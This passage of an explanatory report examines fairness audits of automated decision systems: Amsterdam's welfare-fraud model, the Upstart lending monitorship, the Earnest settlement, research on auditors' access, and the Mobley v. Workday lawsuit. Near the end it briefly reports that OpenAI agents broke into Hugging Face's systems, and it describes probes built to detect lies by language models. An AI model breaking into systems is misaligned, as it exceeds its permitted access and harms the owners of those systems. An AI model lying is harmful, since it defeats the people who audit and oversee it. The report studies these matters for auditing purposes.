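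Chance may also have contributed to the difference between the sexes. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a fifth of all applicants, a 22% difference would be barely statistically significant. With fewer wrong flags, it would not be significant.

The model had replaced caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so the city could not check whether caseworkers would have treated the same people better. The city might have found the problem before anyone was needlessly investigated if it had run a second trial of the reweighted model on new applications, with no consequences for applicants.

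Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. Paul de Koning, who managed it, said that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. It still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. That was a fair summary of the tests before the pilot, but the evidence no longer supports it.

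### How journalists checked the city's results

Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023, and the city supplied them at once. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing data on individual applicants. Instead, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes, the journalists wrote tests, and city officials ran them on the real data. The officials sent back total numbers of right and wrong decisions by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood, before and after reweighting. Other auditors could use the same arrangement where privacy law prevents them from seeing personal records.

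The arrangement depends on trusting the city, because the journalists could not rule out that it had altered the numbers. They saw no sign that it had, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. But the city could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its earlier bias report. Auditors will have trouble reproducing earlier results wherever a deployer has not kept exact copies of its models and data.

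Lighthouse Reports had obtained more from Rotterdam, which used a model with 315 inputs to rank welfare recipients for investigation between 2017 and 2021. The city handed over the model and its code, and accidentally disclosed the training data inside a file of charts. The journalists could therefore change one trait at a time for thousands of people and rerun the model. With everything else equal, the model was 1.25 times as likely to flag women as men, and about 2.2 times as likely to flag people with poor Dutch as people with good Dutch. The journalists could not tell how often the model was wrong about each group, because Rotterdam withheld the results of its investigations. The city's code included a test for such disparities, which the city confirmed it had not used. Rotterdam had suspended the model in 2021, after similar internal assessments found bias that the city could not remove.

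### Whether such systems should exist

Amsterdam's experience can be read as a success for auditing. The city chose a measure of fairness in advance, checked it on live cases, published an unusual amount about the model and stopped when the results were bad. It had been working on the model since 2019, but the live pilot lasted only a few months and covered nearly 1,600 applications, while Rotterdam's model ranked welfare recipients for years. The outside reviews deserve little of the credit, since Deloitte and the data commission had approved the project. The city caught the failure through its own monitoring, and the journalists later confirmed it and found the bias against parents.

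When the city stopped using the model, it went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals too often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why AI systems should be held to a higher standard than people. The mayor and aldermen had made a similar point the month before the pilot ended, in a reply to the city's audit office, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023). They rejected a ban on algorithms and agreed with the auditors that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by 2025.

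Opponents do not think better testing would have made Smart Check acceptable. The Participation Council argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. This argument has some force. If a tool caught all 30 fraudulent applications in 1,000 and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would still put about 49 honest people under suspicion. But caseworkers also make such mistakes, so the argument supports doing fewer investigations as much as it supports using fewer algorithms. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the council, agreed that the existing process was also discriminatory.

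De Zwart goes further and considers it illegitimate to judge people by data about past behaviour, however evenly the errors are distributed. An audit measures how a system treats people, so it cannot determine whether the city should be sorting them in this way. Many benefit recipients seem to share his unease. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that they fundamentally reject AI in welfare decisions, and that a right of appeal raises their trust only slightly.

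Some critics do not want a complete ban. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that has examined systems for government ministries, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions and without protected traits such as gender. De Zwart suggested that the city build a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. This model could also be biased and overlook some groups more than others, but anyone it wrongly selected might only receive an unnecessary letter, not a visit from an investigator.

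## An independent fair-lending monitor at the lender Upstart

Upstart arranges loans online for banks and other lenders, and uses a machine-learning model to help decide whom to approve and at what interest rate. For about three years it let outside monitors test that model. They found that it approved Black applicants at less than 90% of the rate for White applicants, and that a slightly less accurate model would probably have narrowed the gap. Upstart adopted nearly all of their recommendations but rejected their standard for how much accuracy a lender should give up. The company kept that decision for itself, whereas in Amsterdam city officials had decided how to spread their model's mistakes.

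### How the monitorship began

The dispute began when the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, ran a paired test on Upstart's website for its report *Educational Redlining* (2020). The group requested quotes on a $30,000 loan to refinance student debt, using invented applicants who were all 24-year-old analysts in New York City with the same income and savings. The applicants differed only in where they had studied: New York University (NYU), the historically Black Howard University, or New Mexico State, which has many Hispanic students.

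| | NYU | Howard | New Mexico State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual rate | 16.34% | 21.29% | 19.23% |
| Origination fee | $1,231 | $1,960 | $1,862 |
| Total cost over five years | $42,288 | $45,785 | $44,011 |

The Howard graduate would have paid about $3,500 more than the NYU graduate. Senators cited this figure when they wrote to Upstart that month (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2020). But the gap depended heavily on the length of the loan, and for a three-year loan it was only $583. Upstart disputed the study. Like any paired test, the study could not show how real applicants fared.

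In July 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, sent Upstart a letter arguing that its algorithm probably broke two federal laws against lending discrimination (Student Borrower Protection Center, 2020). On 1 December the three parties signed an agreement that required Upstart to contract with Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, as a "neutral, independent, third-party monitor" (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). The firm brought in Sentrana, a machine-learning company, and the statistician Bernard Siskin.

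Before the monitors began testing, Upstart changed its model to group colleges by their graduates' incomes instead of their students' average admission test scores. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group, which included Howard but not New Mexico State. Suppose graduates of these minority-serving colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 would then count the same as another college whose graduates earn $55,000, because both are 10% above their group's average.

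Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the second of four public reports with that title, says that the monitors tested only the revised model and did not measure the effect of the changes. Their work therefore cannot show whether the advocates were right about the original model.

### Estimating race from a name and address

Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so the monitors used estimates that Upstart had already made for its own tests. The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines how common a surname is in each racial group with where the person lives. For each group, it multiplies two numbers:

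P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to two in every 10,000 Black Americans and one in every 10,000 White Americans. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. The calculation assumes that within each racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live.

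The monitors did not then label this person Black. They counted each applicant partly in each group, here as 0.57 of a Black applicant and 0.43 of a White one. This uses everyone's data, but it can hide part of a real gap. In an invented example, 1,000 applicants each have an 80% probability of being Black, and another 1,000 each have a 20% probability. The probabilities are right on average, and the lender approves 45% of Black and 60% of White applicants in both sets:

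| | Black applicants | White applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each 80% likely to be Black | 800 | 200 | 480 |
| Each 20% likely to be Black | 200 | 800 | 570 |

The true ratio of approval rates is 45 / 60, or 0.75. The auditor sees only the probabilities and the last column, and from these estimates that the lender approved 0.8 × 480 + 0.2 × 570 = 498 of 1,000 Black applicants and 552 of 1,000 White applicants. The estimated ratio is therefore 0.90, so the lender appears to pass the four-fifths rule easily when it actually fails.

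The method could also overstate Black applicants' disadvantage if they did better than White applicants with the same surnames and neighbourhoods, because it would miss this difference. If a lender assigns a race only to people above a probability cut-off, say 80%, the Black people it identifies will mostly live in segregated areas and may not be typical of Black applicants.

Relman Colfax left out Native American and multiracial applicants because the race estimates for these groups were too unreliable, but it did not calculate how much errors might have changed the results for the other groups. New York City forbids such estimates in the hiring audits it requires.

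### What the monitors found

Upstart's model predicts how likely an applicant is to default or to repay early, which would cost the lender interest. A pricing engine turns the prediction into an interest rate. If that rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum, Upstart rejects the applicant.

The monitors measured gaps in both approvals and prices. A gap had to be statistically significant and large enough to matter before they would look for a better model. For approvals, they set the threshold at an impact ratio of 0.90, stricter than the four-fifths rule, because a lender can adjust an automated model and test the results much more easily than an employer can redesign a hiring test. For prices, they used the standardised mean difference:

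SMD = (average rate for the group − average rate for the comparison group) / standard deviation of all rates

They treated a value above 0.30 as large enough to matter. If rates had a standard deviation of six percentage points, a group could pay up to 1.8 points more on average without crossing this threshold.

In data from early 2021, the approval ratio was below 0.90 only for Black applicants. Women also had lower approval rates than men, but the gap was smaller. Hispanic and Asian applicants and people aged 62 or over had higher approval rates than their comparison groups. The monitors found the same problem for Black applicants in data from later in 2021, and Upstart reported it again for early 2022.

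Prices were higher on average for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but none of these gaps exceeded 0.30. *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), the Student Borrower Protection Center's press release accompanying the final report, overstated this result by saying that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities".

The public reports also leave out the approval ratios, which Upstart treated as confidential. Readers know that the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 but cannot tell whether it was 0.89 or 0.60. The published figures cover only part of Upstart's business, because the monitors modelled approvals at one bank with an unusually high maximum interest rate. A bank with a lower maximum would reject more people, which could widen the approval gap and narrow the price gap.

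The monitors did not adjust for income or credit history, so the gap does not by itself show that Upstart broke the law. They noted that such gaps are not unusual in credit models. Upstart likewise told National Mortgage News (*Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*) that the disparity was "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities". That may be true, but the monitors still had to find out whether credit scores could be used more fairly, and adjusting for them at this stage would have assumed that they could not.

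The monitors also checked whether any input was a close proxy for race, meaning that it helped the model mainly because of its link with race. No input appeared to be one, including the information about education. But a machine-learning model can combine harmless-looking inputs into a proxy, and the monitors could not test for that. The model did have a disparate impact, which can happen even without proxies.

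### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The third question in lending law has traditionally been the same as in hiring law, namely whether an alternative would meet the lender's legitimate needs with less harm to the group. To find out, the monitors trained many versions of the model, removing different combinations of inputs and adjusting the settings that control how the model learns. They measured the accuracy and racial disparity of each version. An auditor can plot these results and discard any model if another is both more accurate and less disparate. The remaining models show how much accuracy the lender would lose with each reduction in disparity.

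Relman Colfax's third report (2022) concentrates on two of them, Model 2 and Model 4, and compares them with the model Upstart was using:

| Change from the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, reaching at least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
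| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The report withholds the current model's error score, so readers cannot tell whether 4.8 points is a large share of it. The profit figures are easier to interpret, but they assume that the current model predicts every risk correctly, which makes any alternative look worse. They also omit profits from people whom the models would reject but who would have repaid. There may be quite a few such people, since all three models overestimated defaults in a test on past borrowers. But Upstart has repayment records only for people it approved, so nobody knows how accurate any of these models would be for the people Upstart turned down.

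A fairer model could hurt the people it is meant to help if it approved them for loans they could not repay. This is less of a concern with Model 2, which predicted defaults as well as the current model did. Model 4 missed more people who went on to default, although it wrongly flagged fewer who would repay.

### When is another model accurate enough?

The monitors would have recommended Model 2 but not Model 4, while Upstart's rule would probably have excluded both. An invented example with three models shows why. A lender tests each model on five batches of past loans, where a lower error score is better, and also runs each on 1,000 White and 1,000 Black applicants.

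| | Model A (current) | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, batch 1 | 472 | 476 | 486 |
| Error, batch 2 | 485 | 491 | 501 |
| Error, batch 3 | 500 | 505 | 515 |
| Error, batch 4 | 515 | 519 | 529 |
| Error, batch 5 | 528 | 534 | 544 |
| Average error | 500 | 505 | 515 |
| White applicants approved | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Black applicants approved | 480 | 516 | 552 |
| Approval ratio | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

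Model A's error varies widely between batches. The standard error of its average is about 10 points, so the monitors would expect a similar set of tests to give an average between 490 and 510 about 68% of the time. They call this range the uncertainty interval. Model B's average of 505 falls within it, so they would regard B as good enough for the business and recommend it. They would reject Model C, even though it has the smallest gap.

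Upstart compares the models on each of five batches. Model B is four to six points worse than Model A in every batch, so the difference is clearly not due to chance. Upstart would therefore keep Model A.

Upstart has the better method for telling which model is more accurate, because comparing models on the same loans removes the variation between batches. But a real difference can still be too small to matter. The monitors argued that a lender that accepts 10-point swings in its current model's performance can hardly call a five-point loss unacceptable. In a test they cited as support, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the period used to train it, but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. They advised caution about this result, partly because they had used some of the later data to design the fairer model.

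One weakness of the uncertainty interval is that it shrinks as the lender runs more tests, because it measures how precisely the lender knows its model's average error. Relman Colfax calculated an interval of 10 points from five tests and about five points from 15 tests. A lender with plenty of data would therefore have to give up less accuracy than one with little, although losing each point might harm both equally. Some lenders instead set a fixed limit, such as a 5% fall in a standard accuracy measure. Upstart's own practice suggests a smaller limit, since it usually does not update its model for an improvement of less than one point.

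### The final disagreement

Upstart updated its model before the monitors had finished their analysis, so they never formally recommended Model 2. They asked Upstart to apply the same method to future versions. According to Relman Colfax's final report (2024), Upstart now tests for disparate impact before every update and looks for alternatives whenever a group's approval ratio is below 0.90 and the gap is statistically significant. Upstart also developed a newer search technique, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and helps correct them. Because of the cost, it planned to use this technique to reduce disparities only when the ratio fell below 0.80, unless the model was also overestimating a group's default risk. The monitors did not check how well the technique works.

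The parties could not agree on how much accuracy Upstart should be willing to lose. Upstart argued that the monitors' approach was statistically unsound. It also said that, unlike a bank, it depends on money from lenders and investors, who are highly sensitive to the accuracy of its predictions. They would bear most of the direct cost if loans performed worse than expected, and might take their money elsewhere.

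The monitors replied that Upstart had designed its current model to do as well as possible on its chosen measure of accuracy. Almost any fairer model will do at least slightly worse, so a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely adopt one, and its tests risk becoming "window-dressing". Upstart maintained that its approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitors had not verified this. The monitors conceded that a court might side with Upstart, because they knew of no ruling on a comparable case.

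More testing could have produced better estimates of the losses under each model, but it would not have settled who should bear them. With Model 2, Upstart would have earned more in fees, its partners would probably have earned less, and more Black applicants would have received loans. With the current model, some of those applicants bear the loss because they are refused loans. The monitors could measure these effects, but their agreement did not let them decide which model Upstart used.

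Upstart also proposed a programme that would have offered lower rates to traditionally disadvantaged applicants, identified by neighbourhood. The two advocacy groups and the monitors decided not to collaborate on it or endorse it. A federal rule effective 21 July 2026 removes disparate-impact provisions from the credit regulations, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* says the rule practically ends such programmes at for-profit lenders.

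### The Massachusetts case against Earnest

A public authority can demand changes that a monitor can only recommend. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied breaking the law.

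The case also concerned information about applicants' colleges. According to the settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*Assurance of Discontinuance*), Earnest's refinancing model used the average loan default rate at each applicant's college. The office alleged that this made the model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones. It also alleged that Earnest automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card and never tested its models for disparate impact. It said Earnest designed a later model partly or wholly to reproduce earlier lending decisions, which had relied on arbitrary human judgments.

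Earnest must now test its lending models every year, and again after events such as an update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep records of each model's inputs, predictions and results, and report regularly to the attorney general on its compliance. But the settlement assigns the testing to a team inside Earnest.

The public learned much less about Earnest's models than about Upstart's. The allegations include no approval rates or impact ratios, and the settlement does not specify how much accuracy Earnest must give up for a fairer model. The case also came late for many borrowers, since Earnest had stopped using the college default rate in September 2017, nearly eight years before the settlement. The Upstart monitors examined a model while it was in use, but Upstart had replaced it by the time they finished.

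## What auditors need, and why independent audits remain rare

The Upstart monitors could retrain the lender's model, but researchers running name-swap tests often see only a model's answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho compared the benefit to an auditor of seeing inside a model with that of more queries or more computing power. Internal access added little for measuring a fairness gap, but it was decisive when a dishonest developer reported false outputs. Few outside auditors can choose freely among these resources, because companies control the models and much of the data, and have legal and commercial reasons to withhold them.

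### Access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that answer yes or no, on synthetic data about two groups. Each classifier used five inputs, including group membership. The researchers adjusted the training so that some classifiers treated the groups similarly and others very differently. They then measured each classifier's demographic parity gap, here the difference between the shares of the two groups that received a yes.

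The researchers used a second neural network, called a probe, in place of an auditor. The probe estimated the gap from a set of queries and a classifier's responses. The researchers trained it on 1,155 classifiers whose gaps they knew and tested it on 253 others. They varied the number of queries from 4 to 100, and the size of the probe, their measure of computing power, from about 500 to 200,000 parameters. They also varied the probe's access to the classifier. At the lowest level, it received only the yes-or-no answers. At higher levels, it also received the score behind each answer and the contents of the classifier's three internal layers.

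| What the auditor had more of | Fall in the average error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Queries, with a probe of at least 10,000 parameters | 4 to 10 percentage points |
| Computing power | 2 to 10 percentage points |
| Internal access | 1 to 3 percentage points |

Internal access probably helped so little because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor can measure it from the outputs alone, and the main difficulty is getting enough of them. Other questions require more access. For example, the Upstart monitors could not have searched for a less discriminatory model by looking only at approvals.

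The result for computing power is less general. With 100 queries, the probe had to process 5,450 numbers at once, and the smallest probes had only one neuron per layer, so some of the gain from larger probes came from removing that handicap. An auditor can also estimate the gap by subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's, which takes almost no computing power. Even training the probes took little, since a typical run with 100 queries lasted 54 minutes on four graphics processors.

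For the test of false outputs, the researchers trained another 1,500 classifiers and simulated a developer who secretly returns the model's response to a different case from the one the auditor submitted. For example, the auditor might submit an application that the model would reject and receive the model's response to a similar one that it would accept.

The researchers scored the probe by how often it rated a false response as more suspicious than an honest one. With only yes-or-no answers, it scored about 50%, the same as guessing, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. Adding the score behind each answer raised this by 8 percentage points on average. The internal layer nearest the output added 6 points, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 5. With this extra access, more queries helped, up to about 100 per model.

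Those gains bring the average to about 69%, so even with full access the probe would have ranked about three pairs in ten in the wrong order. However, the simulated developer took care to choose substitute cases in which the model was about as confident as in the original. When the researchers dropped that precaution, the score alone exposed almost every false response.

All of these classifiers were tiny and worked on synthetic data. The researchers also trained their probe on more than 1,000 similar models with known gaps, a resource that nobody auditing a commercial product has. The figures show which resources helped most in this setting, but not how much error to expect in a real audit. "Data" in the experiment also meant queries, which an auditor can invent. To examine how a tool has treated real applicants, an auditor needs records of real people and is limited to those that exist.

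### How many people an audit needs

Suppose a hiring tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women in the long run. An auditor who examines a limited number of applicants may miss the gap by chance. The probability of detecting it is the test's statistical power, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

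where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. Here the sum in square brackets is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49 and the squared gap is 0.01, so the auditor needs about 385 men and 385 women. With 100 of each, the test would miss the gap about 70% of the time.

| Selection rates | Impact ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 0.60 | 91 |
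| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | 385 |
| 50% and 45% | 0.90 | 1,562 |
| 10% and 8% | 0.80 | 3,211 |

The second and last rows have the same impact ratio, but the last requires more than eight times as many people because its gap is only two percentage points. Auditors of very selective tools therefore need especially large samples.

Small groups are the hardest to test. If the comparison group is very large, the smaller group can have fewer than 385 members, but an auditor still needs about 190 to detect a gap between 50% and 40%. For a group that makes up 2% of applicants, that means about 9,600 applicants in total. The average position in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications, and 2% of that is 48. With 48 people, the auditor would detect the gap less than a third of the time, even if every applicant's race were known.

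Correcting for multiple tests raises the required sample size further. If an auditor compares 20 groups and uses the simplest correction, which divides the 5% significance level by 20, the required sample rises from 385 people per group to about 730. Combining several jobs gives a larger sample, but it can hide the disparities that disaggregation is meant to find. Combining several years of data for one job is safer if the vendor has not changed the model during that time.

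### How a company can game an audit

A company can mislead an auditor without falsifying any records. Suppose its tool selected 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.67. The company gives the auditor records of 100 selected men, 100 rejected men, 100 selected women and 100 rejected women. In this sample the impact ratio is 1, and the overall selection rate of 50% matches the true one. The auditor could prevent this by drawing a random sample from the complete log, or detect it by comparing the sample with separate records of how many men and women the tool selected.

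A company could also show the auditor a fairer model than the one its customers use. An auditor can check by sending the same cases through an ordinary customer account without telling the company. If the two sets of answers differ more than the answers the auditor gets by repeating a case, the company may be treating the auditor differently from its customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early tool called stampr-AI, which checks online models for changes in their "fingerprints". Such a tool could help an auditor notice changes to the model after the audit, though companies also update models for legitimate reasons.

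Better record-keeping can make some kinds of cheating harder. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades the evidence in audits of AI agents by who could have altered it. The weakest evidence is the system's own account of what it did, followed by logs that its provider controls. Records are stronger evidence when an outside party holds their digital fingerprints, because any later change can be detected. The strongest evidence comes from secure hardware that can prove which software produced a record.

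None of this would expose the hand-picked sample of 400, because nobody altered those records. Ghanem and Al-Bander make a similar point with a service that monitored 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have captured only part of each page. A fingerprint of a partial page can prove that nobody has changed the record, but not that the record is complete. They therefore propose documenting, for every important record, which population it came from, what its creator left out and why.

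Auditors should also be wary of automated tools for detecting deception. In a third experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies by four large language models. With full access and the most data, the probes scored 99% (on the same measure as before) for the kind of lie they were trained on, but averaged only 67% for other kinds. An auditor's tool could similarly detect one way of faking results and miss another.

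### Trade secrets and missing data

Companies often refuse access to protect trade secrets. The worry has some basis, since Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used only ordinary queries to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data or train a cheaper imitation. But their results suggest that an auditor can measure a fairness gap well without seeing the model's internals. Trade secrecy is therefore a better argument for limiting access to code and weights than for refusing a basic fairness audit. The argument is stronger when an auditor needs to check whether the reported outputs are genuine.

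Companies can tightly restrict outside investigators even after a serious incident. In 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only external investigation, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. This was a security investigation, but a fairness auditor working under the same terms would have trouble searching for bias that nobody had named in advance.

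Many companies also lack the data a fairness audit needs, because lenders and employers often do not know their applicants' race. Even when a company has the data, privacy law may prevent it from sharing them. The auditor can then write tests for the company to run, as the journalists did in Amsterdam, but this works only if the company cooperates.

### *Mobley v. Workday* and evidence from the courts

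A lawsuit can sometimes force a company to hand over what it would not give an auditor. In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other through a process called discovery. The most closely watched attempt to use it against hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in California in 2023. Derek Mobley and other job applicants allege that Workday's screening tools disadvantage Black people, women, disabled people and people over 40. Workday denies this. After more than three years, the data have proved hard to get, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

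The plaintiffs asked Workday for the group membership data it had used to evaluate its models for bias. Workday replied that no such data existed, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this in its discovery order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). A year later, Workday told Reuters that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they "do not harm protected groups", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Both statements may be true, since a company can test with invented applicants or with estimates of race, but outsiders can't judge how good the tests were without seeing them.

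The plaintiffs then tried to obtain Workday's bias-testing data, but on 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that it was protected by attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Beeler reasoned that Workday's lawyers had chosen the data, that the testing was done for legal advice, and that Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up this protection by advertising its bias testing in a fact sheet, but Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not give it up.

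Beeler also refused to make Workday produce records of its customers' job applicants. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that under Workday's contract the customer owns this data, and Beeler found that Workday had no right to obtain it on demand. Yet when the plaintiffs subpoenaed outside organisations for the data, some said that the plaintiffs should get it from Workday. An auditor without a subpoena could easily meet the same problem, with the vendor and its customers each referring requests to the other.

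The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's reports to federal agencies on its own workforce. Beeler considered the reports relevant because Workday uses the same AI tools for its own hiring, so they could show what the company knew about possible disparities. But the reports cover only one employer, while Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software.

The privilege ruling gives companies a reason to avoid outside audits. A published audit can become evidence in a discrimination case, while a test that lawyers run for legal advice may stay secret. Maatman and colleagues, whose law firm advises employers, recommend for this reason that companies using AI in hiring run their bias tests under legal counsel. The privilege has some merit, because a company that expected to disclose every bad result might decide not to test at all. But it also lets a company announce that it tests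 for bias while nobody outside can check what it found.

The case has also moved slowly. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective age claim. Mobley had met a "low bar" at that stage, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers were rejecting a judge's accusation of unreasonable delays and talking to other lawyers who might join them. In June, Lin allowed claims under California law to go ahead, along with a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment.

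More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to reject proposed nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability, which it says could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that for most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored or screened them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained in discovery do not include it. Lin is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

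Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence about bias, because a list of rejections does not show any group's selection rate. But with full records, the same comparison could be a useful audit. If the gap in selection rates between groups were larger at employers that used the features, and the employers and their applicants were otherwise similar, the software would be a likely cause.

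### Risks, costs and who controls the tools

Auditors who test without permission avoid negotiating with the company but take on legal risk. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, note that researchers who probe models can lose their access or face legal threats. Companies' terms of use may forbid the tests an auditor wants to run. This is a particular problem for fairness audits, because unannounced tests through an ordinary account are one of the better ways to catch a company that treats auditors differently from customers.

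A common proposal is a safe harbour, a legal protection for researchers who test in good faith. Brundage and colleagues support one, provided auditors follow established good practice. Someone would have to define good practice, and a strict definition could leave out the journalists and campaigners who have exposed many problems.

Cost is another obstacle. In a simple fairness audit, people's time probably costs more than computing power. Gerchick's team spent hundreds of hours just finding New York's published audits, and Amsterdam paid Deloitte €35,000 to review a single model. Specialist staff are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations dedicated to testing the most advanced AI for safety probably employ only a few hundred people full-time. METR, one of the best known, has roughly 21 to 50 staff. Most of these organisations look for dangerous abilities or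 deceptive behaviour, not bias in hiring or lending, so the estimate does not measure the number of fairness auditors.

Money and computing power also affect who can work independently. Adan and colleagues examined 12 projects that evaluated AI for African languages, institutions or users between 2022 and 2025. They distinguish between deciding what to test and controlling the resources needed to test it, such as computers, funding and access to models. Evaluators who controlled the design but not these resources were never more than partly independent. In many projects, African researchers supplied data, language skills and test questions while institutions elsewhere controlled the rest.

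The same pattern appeared among government institutes. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models, though it may have been able to.

Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of being independent, so the link between resources and independence in this study is partly a matter of definition. The practical concern is still sound, because an auditor who relies on free credits from an AI company may be unable to repeat a test if the company withdraws them, even if the auditor chose all the questions and wrote the whole report.

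### No common standard and little demand

An organisation that wants a fairness audit has no generally accepted standard to ask for. Adan and colleagues cite surveys of the auditing field from 2022 to 2025 which found that auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections. In New York, for example, auditors working under the same city rules calculated impact ratios in different ways. When methods vary this much, clients can choose an auditor whose method suits them, and readers cannot easily compare reports.

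Some standards have begun to appear. In December 2025 eight organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. Evaluators should have enough access, computing power and time, and should control their own analysis and how they present the results. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 requires impartiality from bodies that certify organisations' AI management. Neither standard specifies which fairness measure an auditor should use or how large a sample to collect.

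Demand is weak where no law requires audits. Brundage and colleagues describe outside testing of the most advanced models as voluntary and inconsistent. OpenAI and Anthropic have continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent. Vendors of hiring software may have even less reason to volunteer, because the applicants their software rejects are not their customers. Those applicants also rarely sue. Claims Journal reports that experts think this is partly because applicants don't know when employers use AI. Legal duties help only if someone enforces them, and researchers could find only 116 audits from the first 16 months of New York's mandate.

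Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments create demand for audits by requiring them for systems they buy for high-stakes uses. This could work well for fairness audits, since welfare offices, hospitals and police forces are major buyers of the systems concerned. A buyer also has more bargaining power before it signs a contract than an outsider has afterwards. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would benefit from more demand, but the argument does not depend on who makes it.

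### Who should pay the auditor

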